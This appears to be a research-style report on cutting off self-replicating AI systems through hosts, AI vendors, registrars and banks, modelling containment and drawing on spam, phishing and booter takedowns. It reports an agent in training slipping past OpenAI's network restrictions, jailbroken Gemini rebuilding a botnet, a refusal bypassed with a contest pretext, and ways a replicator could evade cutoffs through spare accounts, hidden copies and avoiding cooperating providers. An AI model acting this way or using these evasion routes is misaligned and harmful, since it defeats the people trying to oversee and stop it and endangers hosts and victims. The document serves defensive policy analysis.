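By 2026 some malware no longer depended on a fixed key. PROMPTSPY, an Android program, comes with a Gemini key, but its operators can send it a new key, or a new address for one of their relay servers, through their command-and-control channel, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May. Revoking the key then only interrupts the program until its operators send another. However, they need a channel supplied by some host or registrar to send it, so the vendor should arrange with those companies to revoke the key when they close the channel.

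Attackers also have many stolen keys to choose from. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) describes Aoki, a program that steals passwords and login files and now also collects credentials for Claude, Codex, Gemini and other coding assistants. A thief who uses these credentials appears to the vendor as a known developer and uses up that developer's quota.

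The time that stolen access lasts varies enormously:

| Case in 2026 | How long the use lasted |
|---|---|
| A botnet using leaked credentials | About 24 hours and millions of calls, until revocation |
| One key that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole | About three weeks |
| A hacktivist rotating among stolen keys | A month |

The botnet case comes from Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), and the other two come from Anthropic. The botnet's volume probably led to its detection. The hacktivist mixed his calls with those of the keys' owners, so his were much harder to notice. Even large bills don't always bring a quick response. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day and reach $1 million in total in the worst cases.

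For a system that steals keys at a steady rate, the average number it has working at any time is

$$K = r \times L$$

where $r$ is the number of new keys per day and $L$ the number of days each one lasts. At one theft a day, keys that last three weeks give the system a stock of 21. If they last one day, it has one on average, and if thefts happen at random, it has none about 37% of the time ($e^{-K}$). If vendors revoke each key within two hours, the system has no key 92% of the time. Reducing the life of a key from three weeks to one week would hardly inconvenience it, because one key can serve many copies.

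Customers also have to remove any malware from their machines before a vendor revokes their stolen keys. Anthropic describes a credential stealer that stayed on victims' machines and sent the attackers each new login after the old one stopped working. If a vendor issues such a customer a replacement key, the attackers will get that key too.

Even the customer's security staff may miss the misuse. In a laboratory test, the security company Darktrace used stolen credentials to control a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by exchanging text files through Anthropic's platform. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) reports that all commands and results passed through the address the agent normally uses, so they looked like ordinary work. Anthropic supplied both the model and the communication channel and could have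 cut off both. A standard API key gave access to the files, but an OAuth login, which grants more limited permissions, did not.

Cutting off an agent's access to a model doesn't necessarily shut down what the agent has already built. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used Gemini to run a small botnet in a dental clinic. The whole operation fitted into three text files of about 5 KB. From these, Gemini set up a new control server in six minutes and fixed the errors by itself. The eight infected computers collected their commands from an ordinary web server, so if Google had closed the account afterwards, the criminal would have lost Gemini's help but kept the botnet.

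### Resellers

A reseller or relay stands between the vendor and the user, and some relays pool accounts at several vendors. Each vendor then sees only the relay's address and its own part of the traffic. In its May report, Google suggests that vendors look for these services' network infrastructure. Closing a relay's accounts cuts off all of its users, including any lawful ones.

The company that sells access isn't always the one whose model answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. The customers thought that Kimi was answering. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that criminals marketed Xanthorox as their own AI system, but Google found that it ran on commercial products including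 Gemini. A replicator that seems to have left the big vendors may therefore still depend on one of them, and that vendor may cut it off without identifying it.

### What vendors can tell each other and other suppliers

One group in Anthropic's report switched from its own keys to a victim's as soon as it stole them. The stolen keys came from several vendors, so a ban by one vendor would have changed little. The dating-app operator also used several companies' models, one for conversation and others for suggested replies and pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and gave relevant details to the other providers. It also publishes some attackers' network addresses and domain names for anyone to check.

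This sharing happens after an investigation, too late to stop a system that can change vendors in seconds. Faster sharing would need identifiers that match across companies. API keys don't match, because each vendor issues its own, but payment cards and server addresses might. An agent-file replicator also sends much the same instructions to whichever model it uses, so vendors could compare fingerprints of the fixed passages without showing each other customers' text. A fingerprint of the whole prompt wouldn't work, because the prompt includes the agent's memory, which grows as it works.

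Vendors sometimes learn things that other suppliers need. Google's 2025 report describes an Iranian state group that asked Gemini for help with a script. The script contained the domain name of the group's control server and its encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. An agent-file replicator discloses even more in normal operation, because it has to describe its servers and accounts to the model to manage them. The vendor should save these details and send them to the hosts and registrars concerned before revoking the replicator's keys, because revocation will stop the calls that contain them.

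### What open-weight models have changed

In early 2026, few models could keep an agent working usefully through a long task, and a handful of companies sold access to them. If those companies had all refused to serve a replicator, its files would have been of little use. This made model access the best place to stop an agent-file replicator, even though switching vendors was easy.

The argument no longer holds for replication itself. In Air and colleagues' experiment, an open-weight model on a single GPU was enough to start a chain of copies. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with another open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Help Net Security's November report describes a criminal's server on which several agents compared software before and after a security fix, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. The server was connected to both commercial and local models, and it isn't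 clear which did the hardest work.

Closed models are still better at such tasks. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded more than twice as often as the best Qwen model on Air and colleagues' first target. That probably overstates the gap between closed and open models, because the Qwen models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs and the test left out larger open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. The jobs also took about an hour, so the results don't show how the models compare over several days. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote that open-source models would "soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models behind it.

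Attackers' behaviour also suggests that closed models are worth having. Google names the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main obstacles for attackers. The group that stole several vendors' keys tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Stolen access is attractive partly because it includes the use of someone else's GPUs, but that wouldn't explain the group's interest in one particular model.

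Vendors may have helped narrow the gap by failing to stop linked accounts. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The models that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' experiment belong to the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 families. Anthropic notes that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way.

A replicator needs a model good enough to rent a server, install a harness and recover from errors, but not necessarily the best model. Once open-weight models can do this, further progress by closed models doesn't restore the vendors' control over replication. The replicator doesn't need its own GPUs either, because many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. Each company can revoke a key, but the replicator has far more places to get another than it would with a closed model.

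If the leading vendors revoke access, a system with no fallback stops working. A better-prepared system keeps running but is less capable. It may become worse at earning money, breaking into machines or avoiding mistakes, and any of these declines helps hosts that are looking for its copies. If it falls back on weights that it runs itself, it needs GPUs, so it has to rent or steal computing time from the compute suppliers.

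### Control Room

OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on November 9, 2026, which can stop a research job's model output at most 35 seconds after an order. It works as follows:

1. A research job, such as a training run or a test, gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model on the GPUs, asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
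4. If a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job, the engine refuses the request.

The 35-second delay exists because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it works again. The job's own program can keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains, but it gets no more output from a model, like a harness with a revoked key.

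Control Room's delay is measured from when it receives the order, so it excludes the time taken to notice the problem and decide to act. An incident in September shows how long those steps can take. An agent in training had found a way around OpenAI's network restrictions and was sending questions to an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the case three minutes later. The expected automatic stop failed, staff were unsure whether to end the run, and they ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. With a working automatic stop and Control Room's delay, the episode could have lasted less than 16 minutes, nearly all of it spent on detection.

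Control Room covers only OpenAI's research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) says that OpenAI has separate ways to take down the models it offers to customers. Taking down a whole model would stop a replicator that uses it, but would also cut off everyone else who uses it. A vendor could apply Control Room's check to individual customers, since every API call already carries a key. It can't apply the check to weights on other people's GPUs, because whoever runs the machine chooses the inference engine and has no reason to install one that requires OpenAI's permission.

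### Blocking the wrong customer

A lawful company may run forty agents under one API key, have them work through the night and replace any that crash. To a vendor, this can look very much like a replicator. The important differences are whether the account's owner knows about the copies and whether the copies run on machines the owner is allowed to use. The vendor can ask the owner about the copies, but it often needs a report from a host or a victim to find out whether the machines are being used without permission.

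A customer's stated purpose is poor evidence of their real one. Google describes an attacker with suspected links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system he had broken into. Gemini declined, but gave useful answers after he claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking game with practice targets. Google notes that the same questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

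A pause harms an innocent customer less than a ban does. In July, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session, not just its latest action. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may resume the work after a false alarm. This is sensible when a person's agent misbehaves. But if the agent opened the account itself, the alert may go to the agent. The vendor should then wait for an answer from a person it has identified by other means. It is hard to judge how often automatic stops are mistaken. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how many false alarms led Control Room to stop a job.

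If a key is stolen, the vendor should revoke it and leave the owner's account open. The owner's products will fail until the key is replaced, but that is usually better than paying for the thief's calls.

The refusals that Hugging Face encountered in July were a different kind of mistake, because they blocked people who were trying to stop an attack. To find out what the agents had done, its staff had to give a model large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The attacking agents were not blocked in this way because OpenAI was running its hacking test with reduced safeguards.

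The staff moved the work to GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face reported the problem to the vendors concerned but did not ask them to drop their filters. It advises other defenders to choose and test a capable self-hosted model before they need one. Smaller companies may find this difficult because they would also need suitable GPUs.

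Another solution is a trusted-access programme, in which a vendor checks an organisation in advance and gives it access that ordinary customers don't have. An incident-response team could then submit malicious code during an emergency without a filter blocking it. But Anthropic reports that criminals already try to reach restricted models through these programmes, as well as through AI vendors and evaluators. A stolen key with relaxed filters would be worth more to them than an ordinary one. Vendors could limit the damage by issuing each key for a single investigation and letting it expire after a few days.

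## When only some providers take part

Some suppliers will ignore every request to cut off a self-replicating AI system, and others will be in places where nobody can force them to comply. The remaining suppliers may still be able to stop the system, depending mainly on how many of its new copies end up with them and how long copies survive elsewhere. Nobody has measured either quantity for an AI system, so the numbers in the following model are illustrative.

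### A model with two groups of providers

Suppose each running copy tries to start $b$ new copies a day. A share $p$ of these attempts goes to participating providers, which act when they learn of the system. They refuse a fraction $q$ of the attempts and shut down the copies they do accept after an average of $T_1$ days. Copies at all other providers last $T_2$ days. A fraction $d$ of the refused attempts moves to a non-participating provider and succeeds there. Each copy then leaves an average of $R$ new copies, where

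$$R = b\,[\,p(1-q)T_1 + (1-p+dpq)T_2\,]$$

The term in square brackets is the average running time, in days, that one attempt produces. Multiplying it by $b$ gives the number of further attempts made in that time. As with the reproduction number of an epidemic, the population grows if $R$ is above 1 and shrinks if $R$ is below 1.

Take $b = 0.1$ (one attempt every ten days), $T_1 = 2$ and $T_2 = 60$, and suppose that participating providers refuse nobody ($q = 0$). If each copy also faces a constant daily risk of removal, the population develops like this in the long run:

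| Attempts that go to participating providers | $R$ | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | Doubles every 8 days |
| 80% | 1.36 | Doubles every 98 days |
| 90% | 0.78 | Halves every 156 days |
| 100% | 0.20 | Halves every 2 days |

$R$ falls below 1 at a threshold of about 86%. Just above it, the decline is so slow that the system could keep causing harm for years, because a tenth of its attempts still produce copies that last two months.

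The threshold for other values is

$$p^* = \frac{bT_2 - 1}{b(T_2 - T_1)}$$

| Change to the example | Participation needed |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Participating providers take half a day instead of two days | 84% |
| Copies at other providers last 30 days instead of 60 | 71% |
| Each copy makes twice as many attempts | 95% |

If participating providers already act within two days, making them faster helps little. It helps far more to shorten the life of copies at the other providers, for example by persuading a carrier to disconnect an uncooperative host, as happened to McColo. For a fast replicator, though, speed matters most. At one attempt a day, $R$ would be 2 even if every provider participated, and the population would shrink only if the average removal time were less than a day.

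### Refusal and displacement

Refusing a replicator can raise $R$ if it moves to a provider that doesn't take part. Suppose that 90% of attempts go to participating providers, which refuse half of those attempts. $R$ falls from 0.78 to 0.69 if the refused attempts fail, but rises to 3.39 if they all move to non-participating providers.

A copy that a participating provider accepts runs for two days and makes 0.2 further attempts on average. If the provider refuses it and it finds a home elsewhere, it runs for sixty days and makes six. In the model, refusal therefore beats quick removal only if

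$$d < \frac{T_1}{T_2}$$

which here means that fewer than one in thirty refused attempts succeeds elsewhere. With half of the attempts refused, the population starts growing once about 11% of the refused attempts move.

This result assumes that removal doesn't also cause a move to another provider. If a person or another copy notices the shutdown and opens a replacement account elsewhere just as often as after a refusal, refusing is better, because the system gets the sixty days either way and removal gives it the two days as well. A customer who fails a sign-up check learns of it immediately and can try the next provider, whereas a copy that a host has shut down can't do anything. Whether the system replaces a lost copy depends on how closely its other copies track one another.

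A provider can avoid the problem by telling other hosts when it refuses a customer. If it sends them the payment details and login key, some will recognise the customer, so $d$ falls. It can also remove the customer very soon after accepting it, though even two days may be too long for the victims of a system that is breaking into computers.

China's rules for .cn names were an example of refusal at sign-up. Liu and colleagues found that spammers moved to Russia's .ru and the amount of spam stayed the same. The security company M86 later found that .ru made up a third of the distinct domains it saw in a month's spam, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. In the model's terms, $d$ was close to 1.

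Removal can also displace activity if the people behind it are still free. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports that when a major hub for deepfake pornography closed and new regulation was imminent, posts and requests increased on other sites. Some of these sites also gained newly active contributors, and the growth lasted. On one site, activity was already rising before the interventions, perhaps because users expected them. Suppliers that plan to cut off a replicator should avoid announcing it, since a system with time to prepare can move its copies first.

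### The capacity ceiling

Even if $R$ is above 1, the population can't grow forever, because non-participating providers have a limited number of machines. Suppose they have 1,000 spare GPUs between them and each copy needs two. Once 500 copies are running there, new copies have to go to participating providers or wait for GPUs to become free.

The 500 copies make 50 attempts a day. About 8 of these replace copies that end at the non-participating providers, and the other 42 go to participating providers, where each copy lasts two days. The total settles at about 600 copies, about 100 of them at participating providers. Participating providers then have to shut down about 52 copies a day for as long as the other 500 exist.

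Ecologists describe such a case as a source and a sink. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, applies the idea to AI agents that copy themselves. If each agent in the sink leaves an average of $m$ successors, with $m$ below 1, and a source adds $F$ new agents per generation, the number in the sink settles at

$$\frac{F}{1-m}$$

In the example, a generation at the participating providers lasts two days, so $F$ is about 83 and $m$ is 0.2, which again gives about 100. A participating provider might see every copy on its machines disappear within days and conclude that it had the problem under control, even though new copies would keep arriving from elsewhere.

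A ceiling of a few hundred copies is still much better than unlimited growth, because it keeps the system's earnings and computing power small and gives investigators time. But the ceiling could rise, because providers can buy more GPUs if the system pays well, and models are becoming smaller. Air and colleagues expect each generation of models to bring replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware. If a model that fits on one GPU could do the same work, the 1,000 GPUs would hold twice as many copies. Hosting hardly limits an agent-file replicator, because cheap servers are so plentiful, so only limits on model access could keep it small.

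### Where the model fails

$p$ is the share of the system's own attempts that go to participating providers, which may be very different from those providers' market share. If the system deliberately avoids them, providers with 90% of the market might receive only 30% of its attempts, and $R$ would then be 4.26 instead of 0.78. Market share is therefore a reasonable first estimate of $p$ only if the system doesn't know which providers participate.

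The share can also fall even if no copy works out which providers participate. Suppose copies pass their supplier settings on to their successors, and a few happen to have settings that lead only to non-participating providers. In the example these copies have an $R$ of 6, so they soon outnumber the others. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which clear the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones. His results are theorems about models, and he considers it uncertain when AI systems will evolve this way on their own. Still, the effect requires only that settings vary and that copies inherit them.

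Hidden copies raise $R$ too. If participating providers receive 90% of attempts but never notice 5% of the copies they host, those copies might last sixty days, as copies do at non-participating providers. Effective participation is then 85.5% and $R$ is 1.04, so the population grows instead of shrinking, even though most security teams would be happy with a 5% error rate.

Finally, the model treats copies as independent, but they may help each other. In Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a group of $N$ agents tries together to gain more computing resources, for example by sharing out the search for a security hole. Its chance of success is

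$$s(N) = 1 - (1 - s_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate of a group of size $N_0$, and $\beta$ measures how much a larger group helps. The population grows if $s(N)$ exceeds the ratio of losses to gains: the fraction of agents lost per round, divided by the number that each agent adds after a success. Smaller populations decline and larger ones grow, with the boundary at

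$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_0\left(\frac{1-s_0}{1-s_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $s_{\text{crit}}$ is that ratio. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, they need 20% to grow, and $\beta$ is 0.035. The boundary is then about 463 agents.

This would help a partial cut-off succeed, provided it happened all at once. Suppose 1,000 agents are running. If suppliers shut down half of them, the population grows back from the remaining 500. If they shut down 60%, the remaining 400 die out without being shut down. Suppliers could instead raise the rate of losses by a quarter. The agents would then need a success rate of 25%, which would move the boundary to about 2,900, so the population of 1,000 would decline without any mass shutdown.

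However, nobody knows $\beta$ for this kind of task, and the boundary is very sensitive to it. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.07 lowers the boundary from 463 agents to 86. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and note that OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents. They also assume that resources never run out. A supplier can conclude from the theory that speed and size matter together, but can't use it to decide how many copies are safe to leave.

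Cadotte gives a related example with two groups of agents, in which one might supply login details and the other computing capacity. Alone, each group shrinks by a quarter every generation. Together, starting from one unit each, they reach a total of about 128 units after 15 generations. If a host and a model vendor each studied only the group they could see, isolated from the other, both would wrongly expect it to die out.

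### Participants that nobody has told

A provider that is willing to act may still do nothing because it doesn't know about a copy of the system. The best measurements of this problem come from phishing, in which criminals set up fake bank websites to collect passwords. Banks hire take-down companies to get these sites removed.

Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, collected six months of phishing addresses from several sources, including two take-down companies, and recorded when each site disappeared. The companies believed they removed sites within hours, yet the average site lasted for days. According to Clayton's blog summary, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (Light Blue Touchpaper), the companies gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other, so the company a bank was paying might not know about a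 site on another company's list.

Phishing sites unknown to the company responsible for removing them lasted about five days longer than the others. Sites that the company learned about late lasted about two days longer. Moore found that the responsible company didn't know about more than a third of the pages impersonating banks, according to Harvard Magazine. Once it knew about a page, it could typically remove it within 24 hours. Using a rough model, Moore and Clayton estimated that companies' failure to share their lists of phishing sites put an extra $326 million a year at risk for just the two companies they studied.

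This wasn't an experiment, so the sites that a company missed may have been harder to remove for other reasons. But a difference of five days is large compared with a normal removal time of one day. If a third of copies last five days longer, the average rises from one day to about 2.7. This hardly matters for the slow replicator in the example, which participating providers could contain if they covered 87% of attempts instead of 85%. At one attempt a day, however, $R$ rises from 1 to 2.7 even if every provider participates.

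The average removal time can also be much higher than the typical one. Most phishing sites disappear within a day or two, but a substantial minority last much longer (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2009). If a host removes 95% of copies after one day and the other 5% last sixty days, the average is almost four days. A host that wants to know whether it is containing a replicator should therefore measure the average, including the copies it found very late.

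In reply to the blog post, an executive at Cyveillance, a take-down company, argued that forced sharing would backfire. He said that companies spend heavily on finding phishing sites, and that the best ones would leave the business if they had to give their lists to weaker competitors. He gave no figures. His argument also applies poorly to hosts and model vendors, because they sell servers and model access, not lists of malicious customers.

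### Few banks and many hosts

A few suppliers often serve most of an illegal business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what happens after somebody clicks on a link in a spam email. They collected almost a billion links from August to October 2010, visited the sites and identified those selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders to find out which banks received the money.

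| Supplier | Largest supplier's share of the spam | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | Almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | About 900 registrars, and names for under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosts | Over 10% (Evolva Telecom, Romania) | Thousands of hosts, with virtual servers from $30 a month |
| Banks | Over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | Few willing banks, and a wait of days or weeks for an account |

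Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in spam. If those three had refused, the sellers would have lost nearly all their card income until they found other banks. Levchenko and colleagues argue that banks are also the hardest suppliers to replace. The researchers couldn't find a payment company that would set up an account in less than five days, while a new server or domain name takes minutes.

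The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many sellers still used the same banks. Others had switched, but almost always to a bank already on the researchers' list, and only one new bank appeared. This supports the claim that few banks were willing to take such customers. But three large pharmacy programmes all moved from Azerigazbank to this new bank around January 25, 2011. Even the most important supplier could be replaced, although its customers may have had weeks to arrange the move.

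Levchenko and colleagues didn't test what happens when banks refuse, so the 95% measures how much business depended on the three banks at the time, not the effect of a cut-off. PayPal cut off a different illegal trade in 2017, when it closed the accounts of services that carry out cyberattacks for a fee. The services' revenue fell considerably, and they switched to cryptocurrency, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

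Spam sellers also needed banks because they had to accept ordinary customers' credit cards, and in Western countries only Visa and Mastercard reached enough of those customers. An AI system may not have this weakness. A replicator that sells goods to the public would have it, but one that mainly pays for servers is a customer itself and needs only one means of payment that some host will accept.

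### Repeated takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

Vu and colleagues studied the services that PayPal had shut out. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites known as booters sell such attacks for a few dollars a month. Police in several countries seized booters' domains twice within five months, with help from US registrars and hosting companies:

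| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, of which 9 for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Seized domains registered in the US | 88% | 69% |
| Effect on attacks | Down 20–40% for up to six weeks | None that was statistically significant |

The December seizures took half of all active booters offline. Of the 23 that stayed offline, two openly gave up and tried to sell their software or find other work, and the rest went quiet. The May seizures mainly hit operators who had already come back once and had become quicker at setting up a new site. The nine booters seized twice took a median of one hour to get back online after registering a new domain, compared with eight hours for booters in December.

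US registrars were the ones that cooperated, so the model's critics would expect the share of US registrations to fall, as it did. The second figure covers only 13 domains, so chance could explain much of the difference. The drop is consistent with $p$ falling once operators know which providers participate, and with the most determined people being the ones who remain after a takedown.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks using decoy machines that record attack traffic, alerts from the security company Netscout and the booters' own statistics. Attacks fell after December in all four datasets. But attacks also tend to fall around Christmas, so the researchers treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what the seizures achieved.

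Booters that returned under a new name got 80–90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Customers may have gone to new booters or found other methods. In the booters' own statistics, the two largest services accounted for more than half of the attacks, and they survived both rounds. A replicator has no customers who might lose track of it, so the loss of visitors is weak evidence of how it would fare. The return times are more relevant, since an AI agent can register a domain at least as fast as a booter's operator.

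Police seized 15 booter domains in December 2018, but the effect was temporary. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of the seized services was attracting substantial traffic under another domain within three days. Its operator had registered the new domain in June and left it unused until the seizure, and the researchers' old login still worked there. A replicator could prepare spare accounts in the same way, so suppliers should search for unused accounts linked to a running copy before they shut that copy down.

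### The largest suppliers and random ones

Suppose there are 100 hosts whose sizes follow a common pattern: the second largest is half the size of the largest, the third largest is a third of its size, and so on. If a replicator spreads its attempts in proportion to host size, the ten largest hosts receive 56% of them, while ten hosts picked at random receive 10% on average. To reach the 86% threshold, investigators need the 49 largest hosts to take part, or about 86 random ones.

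The damage to a network depends heavily on which nodes it loses. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* examines this for the internet, where most nodes have few connections and a handful have very many. If 2.5% of nodes are removed at random, the average number of steps between the remaining nodes stays the same, because nearly all the lost nodes have few connections. If the 2.5% with the most connections are removed instead, that average more than triples, and removing about 3% this way breaks the network into fragments.

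Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), tested what this means for stopping a worm. They used the addresses of 359,000 computers that the Code Red worm had infected in July 2001 and a map of the connections between networks, and they ran each scenario 100 times. CAIDA, the research group in San Diego that published their slides, gives the share of routes between vulnerable computers on which some network would block the worm:

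| Networks that block the worm | Routes blocked |
|---|---|
| One large carrier | 46.1% |
| The 10 with the most connections | 88.3% |
| A random 25% of networks at the edge of the internet | 56.6% |
| A random 50% of networks at the edge | 81.1% |
| The 100 with the most connections | 98.9% |
| All | 99.3% |

Blocking by ten carriers achieves more than blocking by half of all the edge networks, and adding everyone else to the top hundred improves the result by only 0.4 percentage points. This is because traffic often crosses several networks, any of which can block it, so a large carrier can protect computers that belong to other companies' customers.

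Most of a replicator's suppliers don't have this advantage. A compute supplier can stop the copies on its own machines but not those on a competitor's, so its influence is limited to its share of the attempts. The simulation is a better guide to what carriers could do, but they would first have to recognise the system's traffic. That was feasible for Code Red, which sent nearly identical messages to every target, whereas an AI system's traffic may resemble any other customer's.

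Investigators should contact the largest suppliers first. Once they have found enough copies of the system, they should instead prioritize suppliers by where those copies are, because a replicator that knows the large suppliers participate will use small ones, which may have nobody available to answer a complaint.

### Cutting several dependencies at once

Hosts can replace one another, so each additional host that participates only adds its own share. A server, access to a model and a means of payment can't replace one another. An agent-file replicator that rents its servers needs all of them, and an attempt fails if any one is missing. If separate cuts block fractions $c_1$, $c_2$ and so on of the attempts, and the cuts are independent, the fraction that gets through is

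$$(1-c_1)(1-c_2)(1-c_3)\cdots$$

Three cuts that each block 70% of attempts together let only 2.7% through. Much weaker cuts can also stop the growth when combined. With 80% participation among hosts, $R$ was 1.36. If model vendors also block 30% of all attempts, $R$ falls to 0.95, which is below the 1 needed to sustain growth. Neither group could have stopped the growth alone at those levels.

The reductions from separate checks don't multiply if the same attempts get past all of them. A front company with valid papers may satisfy the host, the vendor and the bank. In the extreme case, the 30% of attempts that get past one check also get past the others, and three checks stop no more attempts than one. Suppliers should therefore look for different things. A second check of the same company documents adds little, but a bank that looks for unusual spending might catch an attempt that a host's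 identity check missed.

Multiplication also fails if the system can collect what it needs piece by piece. Suppose it can make ten tries, each with a 30% chance of success at each of the three suppliers:

| How the system gets what it needs | Chance of a complete set |
|---|---|
| All three together, starting again after any failure | 24% |
| One at a time, with ten tries for each, keeping whatever it already has | 92% |

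The system can keep a rented server idle for days until it finds a working key, or keep an unused key until it finds a server. If suppliers take turns cutting it off, it therefore still has most of what it needs after each cut. In an extreme mathematical example from Cadotte, a population would die out if either of two sets of rules stayed in force, but it doubles every generation when the rules alternate.

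To get close to the 24%, the host has to shut down idle servers as well as active ones while the vendor revokes the keys. Both need to keep checking until they have dealt with the unused accounts, because the system can start again with one surviving server and one surviving key.

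## Voluntary cooperation and providers' incentives

A hosting company that searches for idle servers and unused accounts has to pay staff to do it, and it loses revenue when it removes customers who pay their bills. Most of the benefit goes to others, such as the companies that the system would have broken into next. If no law or court order requires the search, the host has to decide whether it is worth doing.

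### What a provider gains and loses

The most obvious cost of cutting off a replicator is lost revenue. At the prices used earlier, a replicator with forty pairs of H100s pays its hosts $34,000–54,000 a week, and might be a small GPU firm's best customer. The loss grows with the size of the system, so providers lose the most revenue when they cut off the most dangerous systems. This doesn't apply if the system pays with stolen credit cards, because the host will probably have to return the money anyway.

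Staff also have to read the report, look for linked accounts and deal with the customer. If they suspend a lawful business by mistake, it may sue or leave, and other customers may hear about the error. An operator who controls hijacked machines might take revenge by flooding the host's network with traffic.

A host that cooperates gets fewer complaints and is less likely to end up on blocklists, which can stop its innocent customers' email from arriving. It also avoids bad publicity for keeping a rogue AI running.

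### When each host waits for the other

Suppose two hosts each have copies of the same system. Acting costs each host $10,000: $5,000 in lost rent, $1,000 in staff time, and $4,000 for a 2% risk of a wrongful suspension that would cost it $200,000. If both act, the system collapses and each host avoids $16,000 in complaints, blocked addresses and attacks on its customers. If only one acts, the system survives in a weaker form and each host avoids $4,000. The net results, in thousands of dollars, are:

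| | Host B acts | Host B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Host A acts | A +6, B +6 | A −6, B +4 |
| Host A waits | A +4, B −6 | A 0, B 0 |

If A expects B to act, it does better by acting too. If it expects B to wait, it does better by waiting. Both hosts would prefer the top left corner, yet they can stay in the bottom right one indefinitely. If $\pi$ is the probability that B acts, A should act only if

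$$6\pi - 6(1-\pi) > 4\pi$$

which means that A has to be more than 75% sure of B.

Better evidence makes this much easier. If it reduces the risk of a wrongful suspension from 2% to 0.5%, the cost of acting falls to $7,000 and A needs to be only 37.5% sure. The hosts could also agree on a time to act and let each other see when they have done so. Alternatively, a third party, such as the escaped model's developer, could pay them. If each host received $7,000, acting would be worthwhile for A whatever B did. These payments could be well worth making, because the table leaves out the harm to everyone other than the two hosts.

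A promise to act isn't enough if the customer is more valuable. If the lost rent is $8,000 instead of $5,000, each host gains $3,000 when both act but $4,000 when it waits while the other acts. Each host then waits even if it is certain the other will act, so neither gains anything. A penalty of more than $1,000 for breaking the agreement would make it worth keeping if the other host keeps it too.

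### How suppliers differ

| Supplier | What acting costs it | What it gains | What it will probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud firm | Little, unless it stops an important customer by mistake | Protection for its name and for its other customers | Act on good evidence |
| Low-margin host | Staff time that may exceed its profit on the server | Fewer complaints and blocked addresses | Remove the reported server without looking for others |
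| Registrar | More in staff time than it earns from the name | Less trouble with registries and ICANN | Suspend the reported name only |
| AI vendor whose model has escaped | Bad publicity and possible claims from victims | An end to harm that it may have to pay for | Try to stop the model quickly but hesitate to tell others |
| Bulletproof host | The reputation that attracts its customers | Very little, unless it fears the police | Refuse, or charge the customer more |

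At the rate the US government assumed for identity checks, 20 minutes of a registrar's work costs $34, more than three years' revenue from a domain name that costs $10 a year. A registrar can afford to suspend a name when someone sends it clear proof, but it has little reason to look for related names.

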